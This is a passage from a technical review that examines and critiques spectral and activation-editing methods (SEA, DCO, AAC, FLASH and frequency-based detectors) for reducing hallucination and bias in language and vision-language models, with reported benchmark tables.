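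A filter calibrated on pairs unrelated to hallucination, such as long and short truthful captions of the same image, would help separate these explanations. If it reduced CHAIR scores just as much, the effect would not be specific to hallucination. Xenos and colleagues ran a similar check on steering vectors with their skewed-topic test. Their filter cut the vector's cosine with the topic direction from 0.849 to 0.071, which showed directly that it had removed the nuisance and not just improved a score. The shuffled pairs in the Wiener experiments could have served a similar purpose, but Ali and colleagues used them only to compare covariance statistics and reported no captions from a filter built on them.

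## Filters for bias, truthfulness and faithfulness in text models

Nullu, SRF and the Wiener filter all derive their modes from the differences between paired captions, but three methods for text models identify unwanted components in other ways. Spectral Editing of Activations (SEA), from 2024, uses the covariance between a model's ordinary hidden states and its hidden states for good and bad answers. Dynamic Contextual Orthogonalization (DCO) suppresses some of the attention-head output that is orthogonal to the current hidden state. Adaptive Activation Cancellation (AAC) suppresses unusually high values in entries that a classifier links to hallucination.

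SEA is a spectral filter in the sense used so far. DCO and AAC, both from 2026, do not use a fixed spectral basis. DCO computes a new direction for every token at every layer, and AAC edits individual entries of the hidden state.

### How SEA combines two projections

Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, in *Spectral Editing of Activations for Large Language Model Alignment*, run the model on three versions of each calibration example: the prompt alone (neutral), the prompt with a good answer (positive) and the prompt with a bad answer (negative). They record the feed-forward output at the last token of each, here written h, h⁺ and h⁻, and average over the examples to get two cross-covariance matrices:

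Ω⁺ = average of h (h⁺)^T

Ω⁻ = average of h (h⁻)^T

A singular value decomposition of each matrix gives perpendicular directions, ordered by how strongly the neutral states vary together with the positive or negative ones. The projection P⁺ keeps only the leading directions of Ω⁺, up to a set share of the total squared singular values (99.8% in the main truthfulness experiment). P⁻ instead drops the leading directions of Ω⁻ and keeps the rest. SEA then adds the two results, P⁺h + P⁻h.

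If the two matrices had the same directions, each direction would have a gain of 0, 1 or 2:

| Neutral states covary strongly with | P⁺ | P⁻ | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| both kinds of answer | keeps | drops | 1 |
| good answers only | keeps | keeps | 2 |
| bad answers only | drops | drops | 0 |
| neither | drops | keeps | 1 |

SEA can therefore amplify a mode, unlike SRF and the Wiener filter. Neither projection works alone, because each discards a lot of useful content that the other restores. On the truthfulness test described below, the unedited model scored 36.96, compared with 34.88 using P⁻ alone and 26.56 using P⁺ alone. In practice the directions match only approximately, so the edit also mixes them.

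After adding the projections, SEA rescales each entry i so that its average size over the text's tokens is the same as before:

h_i′ = (P⁺h + P⁻h)_i × √( Σ h_i² / Σ (P⁺h + P⁻h)_i² )

Both sums run over all the tokens. This rescaling partly undoes the filter's edit. In a text of one token, it would restore every entry to its original size and leave only changes of sign. The toy state (3, 1), which the earlier filter turned into (0.84, −0.62), would become (3, −1). More of the edit survives in longer texts. Because the scaling factor depends on the text, SEA cannot be merged into the weights.

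Qiu and colleagues report that replacing the rescaled sum with a plain average of the two projections lowered the score from 39.41 to 35.86, and they attribute the difference to the rescaling. But an average also halves the component along every direction whose total gain is 1, which is probably most of them. The plain sum would have been a fairer comparison.

### SEA on TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA has 817 questions on which common misconceptions suggest a false answer. One is where fortune cookies originated, for which China is a wrong answer and California is among the right ones. The MC1 score is the percentage of questions on which the model gives the best answer a higher probability than any other option. MC2 is the share of probability the model gives to true answers.

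SEA used 2,000 pairs of truthful and hallucinated answers from HaluEval and applied edits to the last 21 layers of LLaMA-2-Chat-7B. This raised the model's MC1 from 36.96 to 39.41, or 20 more correct answers, and its MC2 from 54.68 to 57.15. Using only 25 pairs still gave a small improvement. The table shows MC1 for six models, along with their accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias discussed below.

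| Model | MC1, no edit | MC1, linear SEA | BBQ, no edit | BBQ, linear SEA | BBQ, nonlinear SEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 36.9 | 39.4 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 56.2 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 37.7 | 38.0 | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 37.7 | 37.8 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 58.0 |
| Gemma-2B | 30.4 | 30.7 | 41.8 | 41.9 | 44.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 34.3 | 35.1 | 44.4 | 44.2 | 48.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.8 | 56.4 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 95.7 |

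SEA's truthfulness gain is sizeable only on the first model, although Qiu and colleagues describe the gains as general. On the other five models, SEA answered between one and about seven more questions correctly. Qiu and colleagues chose the settings for the 7B model by cross-validation on TruthfulQA itself. By comparison, the Wiener filter, calibrated on image captions, gained 5.3 points on Gemma3-4B.

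The best evidence that SEA's directions are meaningful is a control that swaps the positive and negative examples. The edit is of the same kind, but MC1 fell to 35.13, below the unedited model's 36.96. The choice of token also matters, since MC1 stayed at 36.96 when Qiu and colleagues averaged over all tokens instead of using the last one. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that the last token of a prompt makes a better steering vector than an average, although Qiu and colleagues' average also included several example questions that were the same in every pair.

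When the model wrote its own answers, a trained evaluator judged 50.67% of them truthful, up from 47.36%. The share that were both truthful and informative rose only from 33.29% to 33.66%, whereas fine-tuning on the same kind of data reached 42.59%.

SEA also slows the model more than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction pairs the score of 39.41 with a slowdown of 3.67%, but that slowdown belongs to a version that edits only four layers and scored 38.31. The version that scored 39.41 edits 21 layers and took 5.93 seconds per example instead of 4.90, a slowdown of 21%.

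### SEA on BBQ

BBQ (Bias Benchmark for QA) covers 11 kinds of social bias. Each question describes two people and asks, for example, which of them is a citizen. The possible answers are the two people and "unknown". Qiu and colleagues used only the version in which the text gives enough information to answer, so "unknown" is always wrong. They calibrated on 1,000 pairs and tested on 5,246 other questions.

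Linear SEA had almost no effect on BBQ. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a linear filter cannot easily separate biased from unbiased answers, because the two kinds of hidden state overlap more than truthful and hallucinated ones do. Their nonlinear version passes every entry of the vector through a function φ, applies the two projections to the result and then inverts φ. They tried three functions: tanh, ELU (which changes only negative values) and the squared exponential

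φ(z) = exp(−z² / 2α²)

where α is a constant to tune. The squared exponential worked best on LLaMA-2-7B, with edits to only the last two layers. The fourth column of the next table is each method's accuracy on the questions where the model named a person, calculated from the two columns before it. Guessing between the two people would give 50%.

| LLaMA-2-7B with | Accuracy | "Unknown" answers | Accuracy when naming a person | Bias score |
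|---|---|---|---|---|
| no edit | 43.0 | 19.6 | 53.5 | 5.8 |
| fine-tuning | 44.7 | 27.0 | 61.3 | 4.3 |
| linear SEA | 43.8 | 18.5 | 53.7 | 6.1 |
| SEA with ELU | 46.6 | 14.3 | 54.3 | 8.1 |
| SEA with tanh | 48.1 | 11.3 | 54.2 | 7.3 |
| SEA with squared exponential | 56.2 | 8.1 | 61.1 | 2.0 |

Nearly all the gain from ELU and tanh came from answering "unknown" less often, and both made the bias score (lower is better) worse. The squared exponential improved the choice between the two people, but just under half of its 13-point gain would have come from fewer "unknown" answers alone. When the fine-tuned model named a person, it was right about as often as the model with the squared exponential. An edit that makes "unknown" less likely could do harm on BBQ's other version, where the text does not settle the question and "unknown" is the right answer. Qiu and colleagues did not test this.

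The squared exponential also loses the most information of these functions. It gives z and −z the same value, so the hidden states (3, 1) and (3, −1) become identical and no inverse can recover the sign. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the transformation loses information, but they did not test the effect of applying φ and its approximate inverse without the projection. Without this control, we can't tell how much of the result comes from the spectral edit and how much comes from distorting the last two layers.

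The side effects are those expected from such a loss. Accuracy fell from 22.83% to 14.90% on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and from 57.78% to 51.93% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Scores on two mathematics tests and on MMLU fell by 1 to 2 points. Accuracy rose by 5.2 points on ToxiGen, which tests the detection of toxic text. On CrowS-Pairs, the model's preference for stereotyped sentences over matched alternatives fell from 64.2% to 58.0%, where 50% means no preference. The linear truthfulness edit did much less damage, losing no more than 1.6 points on any of the six control tasks.

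Improving both truthfulness and fairness with a single edit is also hard. When Qiu and colleagues calibrated one nonlinear edit on both kinds of example, BBQ accuracy was still 54.4%, but MC1 was 37.09, one more correct answer than with no edit. With the linear joint edit, MC1 was one correct answer lower than with no edit.

### Orthogonal to the residual stream

DCO needs no calibration pairs. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations as Orthogonal Noise*, start from the idea that a faithful attention head reinforces what the residual stream already contains, while a hallucinating head pushes it in an unrelated direction. At each edited layer, they normalise the current hidden state, scale it to length 1 and call the result the context anchor, here written a. They split the output o of each head into two parts:

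aligned part: (o·a) a

orthogonal part: o_⊥ = o − (o·a) a

The ratio ρ = ‖o_⊥‖ / ‖o‖ is 0 for a head that only reinforces the stream and 1 for a head at right angles to it. The method compares the heads of one layer by their z-scores, z = (ρ − mean) / (standard deviation), and gives each head a gain of

g = 1 / (1 + exp(β(z − τ)))

where τ is the threshold and β sets how sharply the gain falls around it. The attention block then adds (o·a) a + g o_⊥ for every head.

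In the earlier two-number example, the residual stream was (4, 3), along q_1, and the layer added (3, 1). If one head produces this output, its aligned part is 3 units of q_1 and its orthogonal part is −1 unit of q_2. Applying a gain of 0.1 to the orthogonal part leaves the coefficients (3, −0.1). The earlier filter treated q_1 as the unwanted mode, but DCO preserves it in full because the stream already points that way. For the same reason, DCO preserves a hallucination that began in an earlier layer.

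A more basic problem with treating the orthogonal part as noise is that it contains nearly everything a head contributes, whether that is a hallucination or a name copied correctly from the text. If every gain were 0, attention could only lengthen or shorten the hidden state without changing its direction, and the next block's normalisation would remove most of that change.

Two proposals for training networks take the opposite approach to DCO. Zhai (2026), in *Exclusive Self Attention*, removes the part of the attention output that is aligned with the token's own value vector (the information that the token itself supplies to attention). This improved language modelling in models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, with larger gains on longer texts. *Revisiting Residual Connections* (2025) keeps only the part of each block's output that is orthogonal to the residual stream, on the grounds that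 this part carries new information, and reports better image classifiers. Both results suggest that orthogonality is not in itself a sign of error. They don't refute DCO, because both networks learned under the new rule, Zhai uses a different reference vector, and DCO suppresses only the outliers.

The outliers may not be the heads that Zhao and colleagues have in mind, either. Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.016, so an unrelated head has a ρ of about 0.9999. Since ρ cannot exceed 1, no head can score much higher than that. Suppose 28 of a layer's 32 heads have a cosine of 0.02 with the anchor and the other four have a cosine of 0.5. The 28 heads then have a z-score of 0.38 and the four aligned heads have a z-score of −2.65, so the aligned heads are the outliers and a threshold of one standard deviation above the mean suppresses nothing. Zhao and colleagues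 show a long tail on the orthogonal side in a schematic drawing, but they report no measured distribution.

### What DCO achieves

Zhao and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B. IFEval measures whether answers follow instructions that a program can check. NQ-Open consists of factual questions, given with or without a passage that contains the answer. NQ-Swap replaces the answer in the passage with a false one, and the model should give the false answer. MuSiQue questions require combining several facts. The XSum figures measure the factual consistency of summaries.

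| Test | 8B, no edit | 8B, DCO | 70B, no edit | 70B, DCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (whole prompts) | 70.24 | 74.68 | 77.45 | 85.77 |
| NQ-Open with passage | 69.68 | 74.95 | 71.07 | 79.51 |
| NQ-Open without passage | 29.04 | 30.92 | 40.08 | 43.62 |
| XSum (consistency) | 47.61 | 56.70 | 61.32 | 60.87 |
| NQ-Swap | 60.62 | 62.96 | 76.11 | 75.33 |
| TruthfulQA (MC1) | 39.41 | 40.39 | 49.57 | 48.23 |
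| MuSiQue with passages | 58.83 | 58.26 | 68.56 | 67.89 |

The gains on the first two tests are large, but they do not follow the pattern expected from the theory. NQ-Swap is the closest match to the problem Zhao and colleagues describe, in which a model's memory overrides the text in front of it. In their example, a passage describes a phone from "Banana Inc.", but the unedited model attributes the phone to Apple. On NQ-Swap, DCO raised the small model's score by 2.3 points and lowered the large model's by 0.8. Context-aware decoding, which compares the model's predictions with and without the passage, reached 74.21 and 84.70. DCO also improved the large model by 3.5 points on NQ-Open without a passage, where there is no context to be faithful to.

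Another weakness is that Zhao and colleagues use different values of τ and β for different tasks, stricter for NQ-Swap and looser for MuSiQue, and do not publish them. Someone using the method on mixed requests would have to know the type of each task in advance. Zhao and colleagues also call the improvements statistically significant but report no significance test.

DCO needs only one pass through the model, and the extra arithmetic per head grows linearly with the length of the hidden state. Zhao and colleagues infer from this that the slowdown is negligible, but give no timings. The method needs each head's output separately, whereas a transformer normally needs only the sum of the heads' outputs.

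### Cancelling noise in fifty entries

*Adaptive Activation Cancellation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) treats hallucination as noise to be cancelled. As in Wiener filtering, the hidden state is modelled as a truthful part plus interference. Noise-cancelling headphones use a microphone to pick up outside noise, estimate how much of it reaches the ear and subtract that estimate. Yocam and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no such separate measurement of the noise, so it must estimate the noise from the hidden state that contains it.

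To do this, they train a logistic regression classifier, or probe, at each layer to tell hallucinated from truthful examples by the last token's hidden state. They choose the layer where the probe works best, which was near the middle of all three models they tested. At that layer they take the 50 entries of h with the largest weights in the direction of hallucination. The baseline b_j for each entry is the value that 80% of truthful examples stay below. While the model generates text, a hook (code that intercepts a layer's output) applies the following edit to those entries:

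h_j′ = h_j − 0.9 P max(h_j − b_j, 0)

P is the probe's estimated probability of hallucination, and the hook does nothing if P is 0.45 or less. If the baseline is 1, the entry is 3 and P is 0.8, the excess is 2 and the edit lowers the entry to 1.56.

Selecting single entries is questionable, because rotating the whole residual stream leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but would change which 50 entries the probe selects. One offline variant also applies a Fourier transform across the 50 entries and keeps the five strongest components of the excess. The order of the entries is arbitrary, although Yocam and colleagues argue that entries active together lie near each other. Shuffling the entries before the transform would test this argument.

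The evidence that AAC works is thin. On 100 TruthfulQA questions, AAC changed the number of correct answers from 24 to 23 with OPT-125M, from 29 to 28 with Phi-3-mini and from 29 to 33 with LLaMA-3-8B. Yocam and colleagues set aside the first two results because the baselines are near chance, but they keep the third, which has the same baseline as Phi-3-mini. DoLa, which contrasts the predictions of early and late layers, increased the number of correct answers with LLaMA-3-8B by eight.

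The main claim is that the hook is the only variant that improves "downstream accuracy" on all three models. This figure appears to measure how well the hidden states can be classified as truthful or hallucinated, not how often the model answers correctly. The increases correspond to three, one and one more correct classifications out of 150. If the hook removed the signs of hallucination, the hidden states should become harder to classify.

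They also measure selectivity, which is the drop in the probe's hallucination estimate on hallucinated examples divided by the change on truthful ones. In the abstract, selectivity on LLaMA-3-8B is 5.94, compared with 1.69 for a steering vector. In the main comparison of methods, however, the real-time hook scored only 1.35 on that model, 0.98 on Phi-3-mini and −0.26 on OPT-125M, where the probe's estimate rose slightly on hallucinated examples. The measure is partly circular because it uses the same probe used to choose the entries.

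Yocam and colleagues present AAC's lack of side effects as one of its strongest properties. On every model, perplexity on 80 Wikipedia sentences was identical to four digits with and without the hook. An active edit should change at least the last digit, so the hook probably never switched on for these sentences. Staying off for such text would be useful, but this result doesn't show that the edit is harmless when it is on. The number of correct answers on 100 MMLU questions changed by at most one.

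### Fixed and input-dependent filters

SRF, Nullu and the Wiener filter are fixed filters that multiply every hidden state at a given layer by the same matrix F. They can therefore be merged into the weights, and their effect on any direction is known in advance. DCO and AAC are input-dependent because they compute their gains from the current hidden state. SEA is in between, with fixed projections but a scaling factor that varies with the text.

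An input-dependent filter can leave harmless tokens unchanged, whereas a fixed filter weakens the same modes in every sentence. However, the input-dependent filter needs extra computation for each token and a reliable way to detect what to suppress, because detection errors make it act on the wrong tokens. Neither DCO nor AAC can be merged into a weight matrix, since their edits are not linear.

AAC provides the only direct comparison between the two approaches. Yocam and colleagues replaced P with 1, so the strength no longer depended on the probe's estimate. The table shows how much the probe's hallucination estimate fell on each kind of example.

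| Model | Strength | Hallucinated examples | Truthful examples | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | constant | 0.0421 | 0.0124 | 3.39 |
| | varying with P | 0.0259 | 0.0074 | 3.48 |
| Phi-3-mini | constant | 0.0190 | 0.0128 | 1.49 |
| | varying with P | 0.0148 | 0.0092 | 1.62 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | constant | 0.0244 | 0.0042 | 5.83 |
| | varying with P | 0.0184 | 0.0031 | 5.94 |

Varying the strength reduced the effect on truthful examples by 26% to 40%, which Yocam and colleagues emphasise, but it also reduced the effect on hallucinated examples by 22% to 38%. Most of the apparent benefit therefore comes from a weaker edit, which a smaller constant would also provide. The comparison is an incomplete test because even the constant version acts only on entries above their baselines. For DCO, the equivalent control, which Zhao and colleagues did not include, would give every head the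 same gain, with the same average strength.

### When a true answer is the unusual one

DCO and AAC both treat what stands out as probable noise, but a correct but surprising fact may stand out in the same way. In the fortune cookie question, if the early layers already favor China, a head that retrieves California adds a direction that the stream lacks, so DCO counts it as more orthogonal than a head that repeats the misconception.

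Some of the results above bear on this objection. The familiar answer to a TruthfulQA question is often false, and the right answer to an NQ-Swap question contradicts what the model has learned. DCO raised both scores slightly for the 8B model but lowered both for the 70B model. A larger model has probably absorbed more of the familiar answers, which would fit the objection, but two models are too few to establish a trend. On MuSiQue with passages, where each step must bring in a new fact, DCO scored slightly below the unedited model at both sizes, with or without written reasoning.

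AAC's baselines help estimate how often unusually high values come from truthful examples. By construction, 20% of truthful examples exceed the baseline for each entry. Yocam and colleagues report a gap of 16.4 percentage points above the baseline for LLaMA-3-8B. If this means that 36.4% of hallucinated examples exceed it, then with equal numbers of both kinds, more than a third of the high values come from truthful examples. The probe's threshold should protect many of these, but the probe has weaknesses of its own. The statement that Angelina Jolie will star in *The Tourist* was among the examples that most strongly activated the selected entries in all three models. It is wrong only because it is out of date, since she starred in the film in 2010. The other examples include national stereotypes, superstitions and celebrity gossip, which suggests that the entries respond partly to the topic.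 Yocam and colleagues also found that probes trained on TruthfulQA transferred less well to HaluEval as the models got larger.

A direct test would vary truth and familiarity independently, using common truths, common misconceptions, surprising truths and surprising falsehoods. A filter that detects falsehood should suppress the misconceptions and spare the surprising truths, while one that detects unfamiliarity would do the opposite.

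SEA depends less on this assumption because it uses examples of both good and bad answers. A direction that covaries with neither, as one for a rare fact might, has a total gain of 1 and passes through unchanged. Only P⁻ preserves such directions. Using P⁺ alone discards them, which may be why it lowered the model's TruthfulQA score by ten points.

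## Filtering by frequency along the text or through the layers

DCO and AAC act on what stands out within a single hidden state, while a filter along the text acts on what stands out from the neighbouring tokens. One feature's values along the text can be written as a sum of waves. The slow waves describe what persists over a passage, such as its topic, and the fast ones describe what changes from word to word.

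### A four-token example

The discrete Fourier transform computes the strength of each wave. For a feature with values x_0, x_1, …, x_(N−1) over N tokens, it is

X_k = Σ x_t e^(−2πikt/N)

The sum runs over all tokens t, and k is the number of full cycles the wave completes over the text. X_0 is the sum of the values, so it determines their average. The fastest possible wave changes sign at every token. A low-pass filter has a gain of 1 for slow waves and a gain at or near 0 for fast ones.

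Suppose the values over four tokens are (6, 2, 4, 0). They split into three parts:

average: (3, 3, 3, 3)

one cycle: (1, 1, −1, −1)

alternating: (2, −2, 2, −2)

Removing the alternating part leaves (4, 4, 2, 2), a high first half and a low second half.

The Fourier transform treats the text as a loop in which the last token is next to the first. In the example, the filtered fourth value includes a quarter of the first token's value, as much as it includes of the third's. The discrete cosine transform avoids this by continuing the series in mirror image at each end:

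X_k = Σ x_t cos(πk(2t + 1) / 2N)

Here k counts half-cycles.

Tamkin and colleagues applied cosine filters to BERT, an early transformer that reads text without generating it. They wanted to separate the scales of language, from parts of words to whole documents, rather than correct errors. They also built the filters into a network as a "prism layer", which confines different neurons to different frequency ranges. After training, the model was more sensitive to interactions between distant tokens, and its representations did about as well as BERT's, or better, on tasks at several scales. But this network could adapt to the filters during training, which is not possible when a filter is added to a finished model.

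### Tokens that do not exist yet

BERT has the whole text from the start, but a model that generates text does not. In the example, the first filtered value depends on the fourth token. If the fourth value were 8 instead of 0, the alternating part would vanish and the first value would stay at 6 instead of falling to 4. But by the time the fourth token exists, the model has already used the first token's hidden state to choose the second. Filtering everything again after each new token would be slow, because models normally store and reuse their results for earlier tokens, and it could not change words already written.

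A causal filter uses only the current and earlier tokens. The simplest one averages each value with the one before it, which turns (6, 2, 4, 0) into (6, 4, 3, 2). From the second token on, this removes the alternating part but also blurs the step between the two halves. Averaging over more tokens removes more of the fast variation but mixes more of the earlier hidden states into the current one, which is a serious drawback when the current state has to determine the next word.

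### Low-pass filtering of noisy queries

Classifying finished text avoids the problem. Bogachov and colleagues studied chatbots that must work out what a customer wants from a message padded with greetings and asides. They tested whether low-pass filtering the final hidden states of Llama-3.2-1B makes the classification more accurate. They used BANKING77, which has 13,083 banking queries with 77 possible intents, and CLINC150, which has 23,700 queries, most of them spread over 150 intents. To make noisy versions of the queries, they used a program that added greetings, self-corrections, follow-up questions and occasional typos, in different styles for training and testing.

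A classifier needs one vector per query, so it has to pool the hidden states of all the tokens. Bogachov and colleagues compared the mean, the maximum of each feature, the last token's state, and a weighted average with learned weights ("attention pooling"). They tested each with and without the filter, and also tested Llama's default classifier, which uses the last token. They used ten random seeds, for a total of 360 runs. The table shows average F1 scores.

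| Pooling | Filter | BANKING77, clean | BANKING77, noisy | CLINC150, clean | CLINC150, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | no | 88.80 | 87.67 | 86.66 | 86.42 |
| Mean | no | 88.65 | 86.43 | 83.11 | 83.66 |
| | yes | 82.17 | 86.38 | 83.25 | 83.82 |
| Maximum | no | 89.63 | 88.89 | 88.26 | 88.88 |
| | yes | 89.07 | 88.37 | 86.84 | 87.75 |
| Last token | no | 90.79 | 89.97 | 89.56 | 88.78 |
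| | yes | 90.42 | 89.33 | 86.95 | 87.69 |
| Attention | no | 90.74 | 90.31 | 88.81 | 89.25 |
| | yes | 84.49 | 90.19 | 86.79 | 88.32 |

The filter lowered the score in 14 of the 16 comparisons, and the two increases were under 0.2 points. Some of the differences are not small relative to the variation between runs, although Bogachov and colleagues describe them that way. With last-token pooling on clean CLINC150, for example, the filter lowered the score by 2.6 points, more than twice the standard deviation of either set of runs.

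Low-pass filtering before mean pooling should have no effect, because the mean depends only on X_0, which the filter leaves unchanged. It had almost none on three of the datasets, but on clean BANKING77 mean pooling lost 6.5 points. Padding, the empty tokens added to make queries equally long, could let the filter change the mean, but it would affect all four datasets. A problem with the BANKING77 runs seems more likely, especially as their scores varied much more than usual. Bogachov and colleagues attribute attention pooling's 6.3-point loss on the same data to the removal of useful detail, but the same problem may explain it.

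Low-pass filtering is also poorly suited to this kind of noise. In one of the paper's examples, "I'm receiving an error message" precedes a question about unblocking a PIN. The phrase spans several consecutive tokens, so it resembles the slow pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) more than the alternating one, and the filter keeps it. The noise also had little effect without a filter, lowering F1 by only 0.8 points on each dataset with last-token pooling.

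Simpler changes helped more. Replacing the default classifier with attention pooling raised F1 on the noisy data by 2.6 and 2.8 points. Last-token pooling with the same kind of classifier gained 2.3 and 2.4 points, so most of the improvement came from the new classifier and not from the learned weights.

These results apply to one small model and one cutoff. The filter kept the lowest 40% of frequencies, after a preliminary test in which lower cutoffs hurt and higher ones were no better than no filter. Bogachov and colleagues also trained small additional matrices inside the model for every configuration, so it could partly compensate for the filter.

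### Using frequency to detect hallucinations

Frequency has been more useful for detecting hallucinations than for preventing them. Li and colleagues track each feature from layer to layer, measure the strength of its strongest frequency component (excluding the average), and feed these strengths to a small trained network. They measure success by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random hallucinated answer higher than a random correct one, where guessing gives 50%. On four sets of questions, their detector scored 81% to 87% with LLaMA-3.1-8B and 83% to 95% with Qwen-2.5-7B, higher than every other method they compared. Their detector has an advantage because it learns from labelled examples, while many of the other methods, such as perplexity, need none.

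It is less clear that fluctuation with depth explains the result. At every layer, Li and colleagues record the attention output, the residual stream after adding it, the feed-forward output, and the stream after adding that. The recorded series therefore alternates between small additions and running totals. If a feature has a value of about 3 in the stream and each block adds about 0.1, the series is roughly (0.1, 3, 0.1, 3, …), and its strongest wave is this alternation. The wave's strength then mostly reflects the feature's average size. The Fourier version beat one that used each feature's maximum, but a version using the average would be a closer control.

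*A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* defines frequency through attention. If W_ij is the average attention between tokens i and j in the two directions, the roughness of a feature x is

x^T L x = Σ W_ij (x_i − x_j)²

where the sum runs over pairs of tokens. As in Shuman and colleagues' graph filters, the eigenvectors of the matrix L with large eigenvalues are the high frequencies. In three GPT-2 models, the high frequencies held 12% to 14% of the final layer's energy for factual sentences and 20% to 22% for contradictions such as "Two plus two equals seven". But ordinary factual errors looked almost exactly like true statements.

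The detector in *A Graph Signal Processing Framework* uses the second-smallest eigenvalue of L, which measures how well connected the tokens are, rather than the high frequencies. It applies a separate threshold for each subject. It classified 71 of 80 sentences correctly, compared with 60 for perplexity and 50 for always answering "factual". The signal may not carry over to other models. For factual errors, this eigenvalue rose from 0.77 to 0.81 in GPT-2 but fell from 0.80 to 0.20 in Qwen2.5-7B.

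A third kind of detector measures how abruptly attention changes along the text. In *Detecting Contextual Hallucinations in Large Language Models with Frequency-Aware Attention*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a passage about South America that mentions a rainy season without dates. LLaMA-2-7B adds that the season runs from December to March, and as it generates "December", its attention jumps between positions in the passage. For every attention head, they compute the high-frequency energy of its weights over the passage and over the answer so far. A linear classifier combines the resulting 2,048 numbers. Its average AUROC was 0.81 on LLaMA-7B, 0.82 on LLaMA-13B and 0.85 on Mistral-7B. Lookback Lens, which only compares how much attention goes to the passage and to the answer, scored 0.79, 0.80 and 0.85.

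High frequencies gave better detection than low ones, but jagged attention is not necessarily a fault. A head that copies a name from the passage may put all its weight on one token. Over four tokens, the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) contain an alternating part of (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, −0.25), whereas evenly spread weights contain none. In the classifier, high energy can also count as a good sign in some heads and a bad sign in others. Qi and colleagues report the average absolute value of the coefficients, so the analysis does not show which heads are which.

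Even a perfect detector of this kind would not correct the errors it found. Removing the alternating part from the copying head's weights gives (0.75, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25), so the head now gathers information from three irrelevant tokens, one of them with a negative weight. Similarly, smoothing "seven" in the false sum would make its hidden state more like those of the surrounding words, but would not turn it into "four". A high-frequency pattern may be a consequence of an error elsewhere in the network. To find out, researchers would have to filter out the pattern while the model generates text and count the errors. Qi and colleagues state that they do not aim to prevent hallucination.

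### Interventions on weights and on image tokens

In *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models through Spectral Modulation*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2024) filter weight matrices by frequency rather than hidden states. They apply a two-dimensional Fourier transform to feed-forward weights and shrink the high frequencies. Average accuracy over ten tasks rose by 8 to 10 points in three models.

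Frequency has no clear meaning in a weight matrix, because the order of its rows and columns is arbitrary, like the order of the entries in a hidden state. The gains may come more from tuning, since Sun and colleagues searched for the best settings separately for each model and task. On a two-answer reasoning test, GPT-J scored 37.13 before the edit and Vicuna scored 62.88 after it. The two scores add up to 100 apart from rounding, as they would if GPT-J always gave one answer and the edited Vicuna always gave the other.

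Image tokens have an order because they form a grid. They are also all present before the first word of the answer, so a filter across them doesn't need future tokens. *Beyond Attention Imbalance* (Lu, Suo and colleagues, 2026) uses these properties in FLASH, which filters attention in vision-language models. An attention head computes its weights from a score for each token. FLASH edits these scores and the tokens' value vectors in heads that it selects for their response to the image.

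The two edits target different errors. Sometimes a model attends to the right place but mistakes what is there, such as a bench for a chair. For this, FLASH is meant to strengthen fine detail in the values. In other cases attention gets stuck on an irrelevant patch, so FLASH smooths the scores. It takes a two-dimensional cosine transform and multiplies each component by

g = (1 − λ) + λ / (1 + e^(D − c))

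where D is the component's frequency, c is the cutoff and λ sets the strength. With λ = 0.9, the gain falls from about 1 for broad patterns to about 0.1 for fine ones. FLASH then rescales the scores to their original overall size. This also changes the average score of the image tokens, so it can shift attention between image and text as well as smoothing it.

FLASH edits the values by raising the size of each frequency component to a power that increases with frequency, from about 1 to 2.2 in LLaVA-1.5. Unlike in a filter with fixed gains, the gain depends on the component's size. A power of 2.2 raises a component of size 2 to 4.6 but reduces one of size 0.5 to 0.22. Whether the edit strengthens fine detail therefore depends on the scale of the model's values.

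FLASH improves answers to yes-or-no questions on POPE, but its effect on captions depends on the test. AMBER, another caption benchmark, measures the share of captions that contain a hallucination and the share of the image's objects that the captions mention.

| Model | Method | POPE accuracy | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | AMBER, hallucinated | AMBER, mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | none | 84.6 | 48.1 | 12.8 | 30.5 | 51.0 |
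| | FLASH | 85.7 | 47.5 | 12.6 | 25.0 | 51.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | none | 85.3 | 42.8 | 11.9 | 26.5 | 50.3 |
| | FLASH | 86.0 | 42.7 | 11.8 | 23.0 | 50.5 |
| Shikra | none | 81.6 | 49.2 | 13.8 | 42.0 | 52.8 |
| | FLASH | 83.0 | 49.6 | 14.1 | 35.8 | 52.7 |

On AMBER, FLASH reduced the share of captions with hallucinations by 3.5 to 6.3 points and lowered the share of objects mentioned by at most 0.1. CHAIR scores barely moved, and Shikra's got slightly worse. The POPE gain on the smaller LLaVA model was about 98 of 9,000 questions. On the POPE version with random absent objects, precision rose from 89.4% to 92.2% while recall fell from 88.4% to 87.5%, so part of the change comes from the model answering "no" more often.

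The ablations give little support to the theory behind FLASH. If the two edits corrected different errors, their benefits should roughly add up, but they raised POPE accuracy by 0.8 and 0.9 points separately and by only 1.1 together. Editing all heads instead of the selected ones gave almost the same accuracy (85.69 against 85.70). Raising λ for the scores from 0.1 (hardly any smoothing) to 0.9 (a great deal) changed accuracy on the random questions by 0.03 points, or one question in 3,000.

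FLASH also takes 1.69 times as long as the unedited model. The competing methods take 1.87 to 2.58 times as long, mostly because they run the model twice and compare the outputs. Lu and colleagues do not know whether FLASH would work in models like MiniGPT-4, which compress the image tokens into a smaller set, because the compressed tokens no longer form a grid.

In a preliminary experiment, Lu and colleagues low-pass filtered the hidden states themselves. Performance held steady when they removed up to about 40% of the frequencies, began to fall at 50% and collapsed by 80%. The pattern was similar to that with the noisy queries.

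### Numbers and months as periodic features

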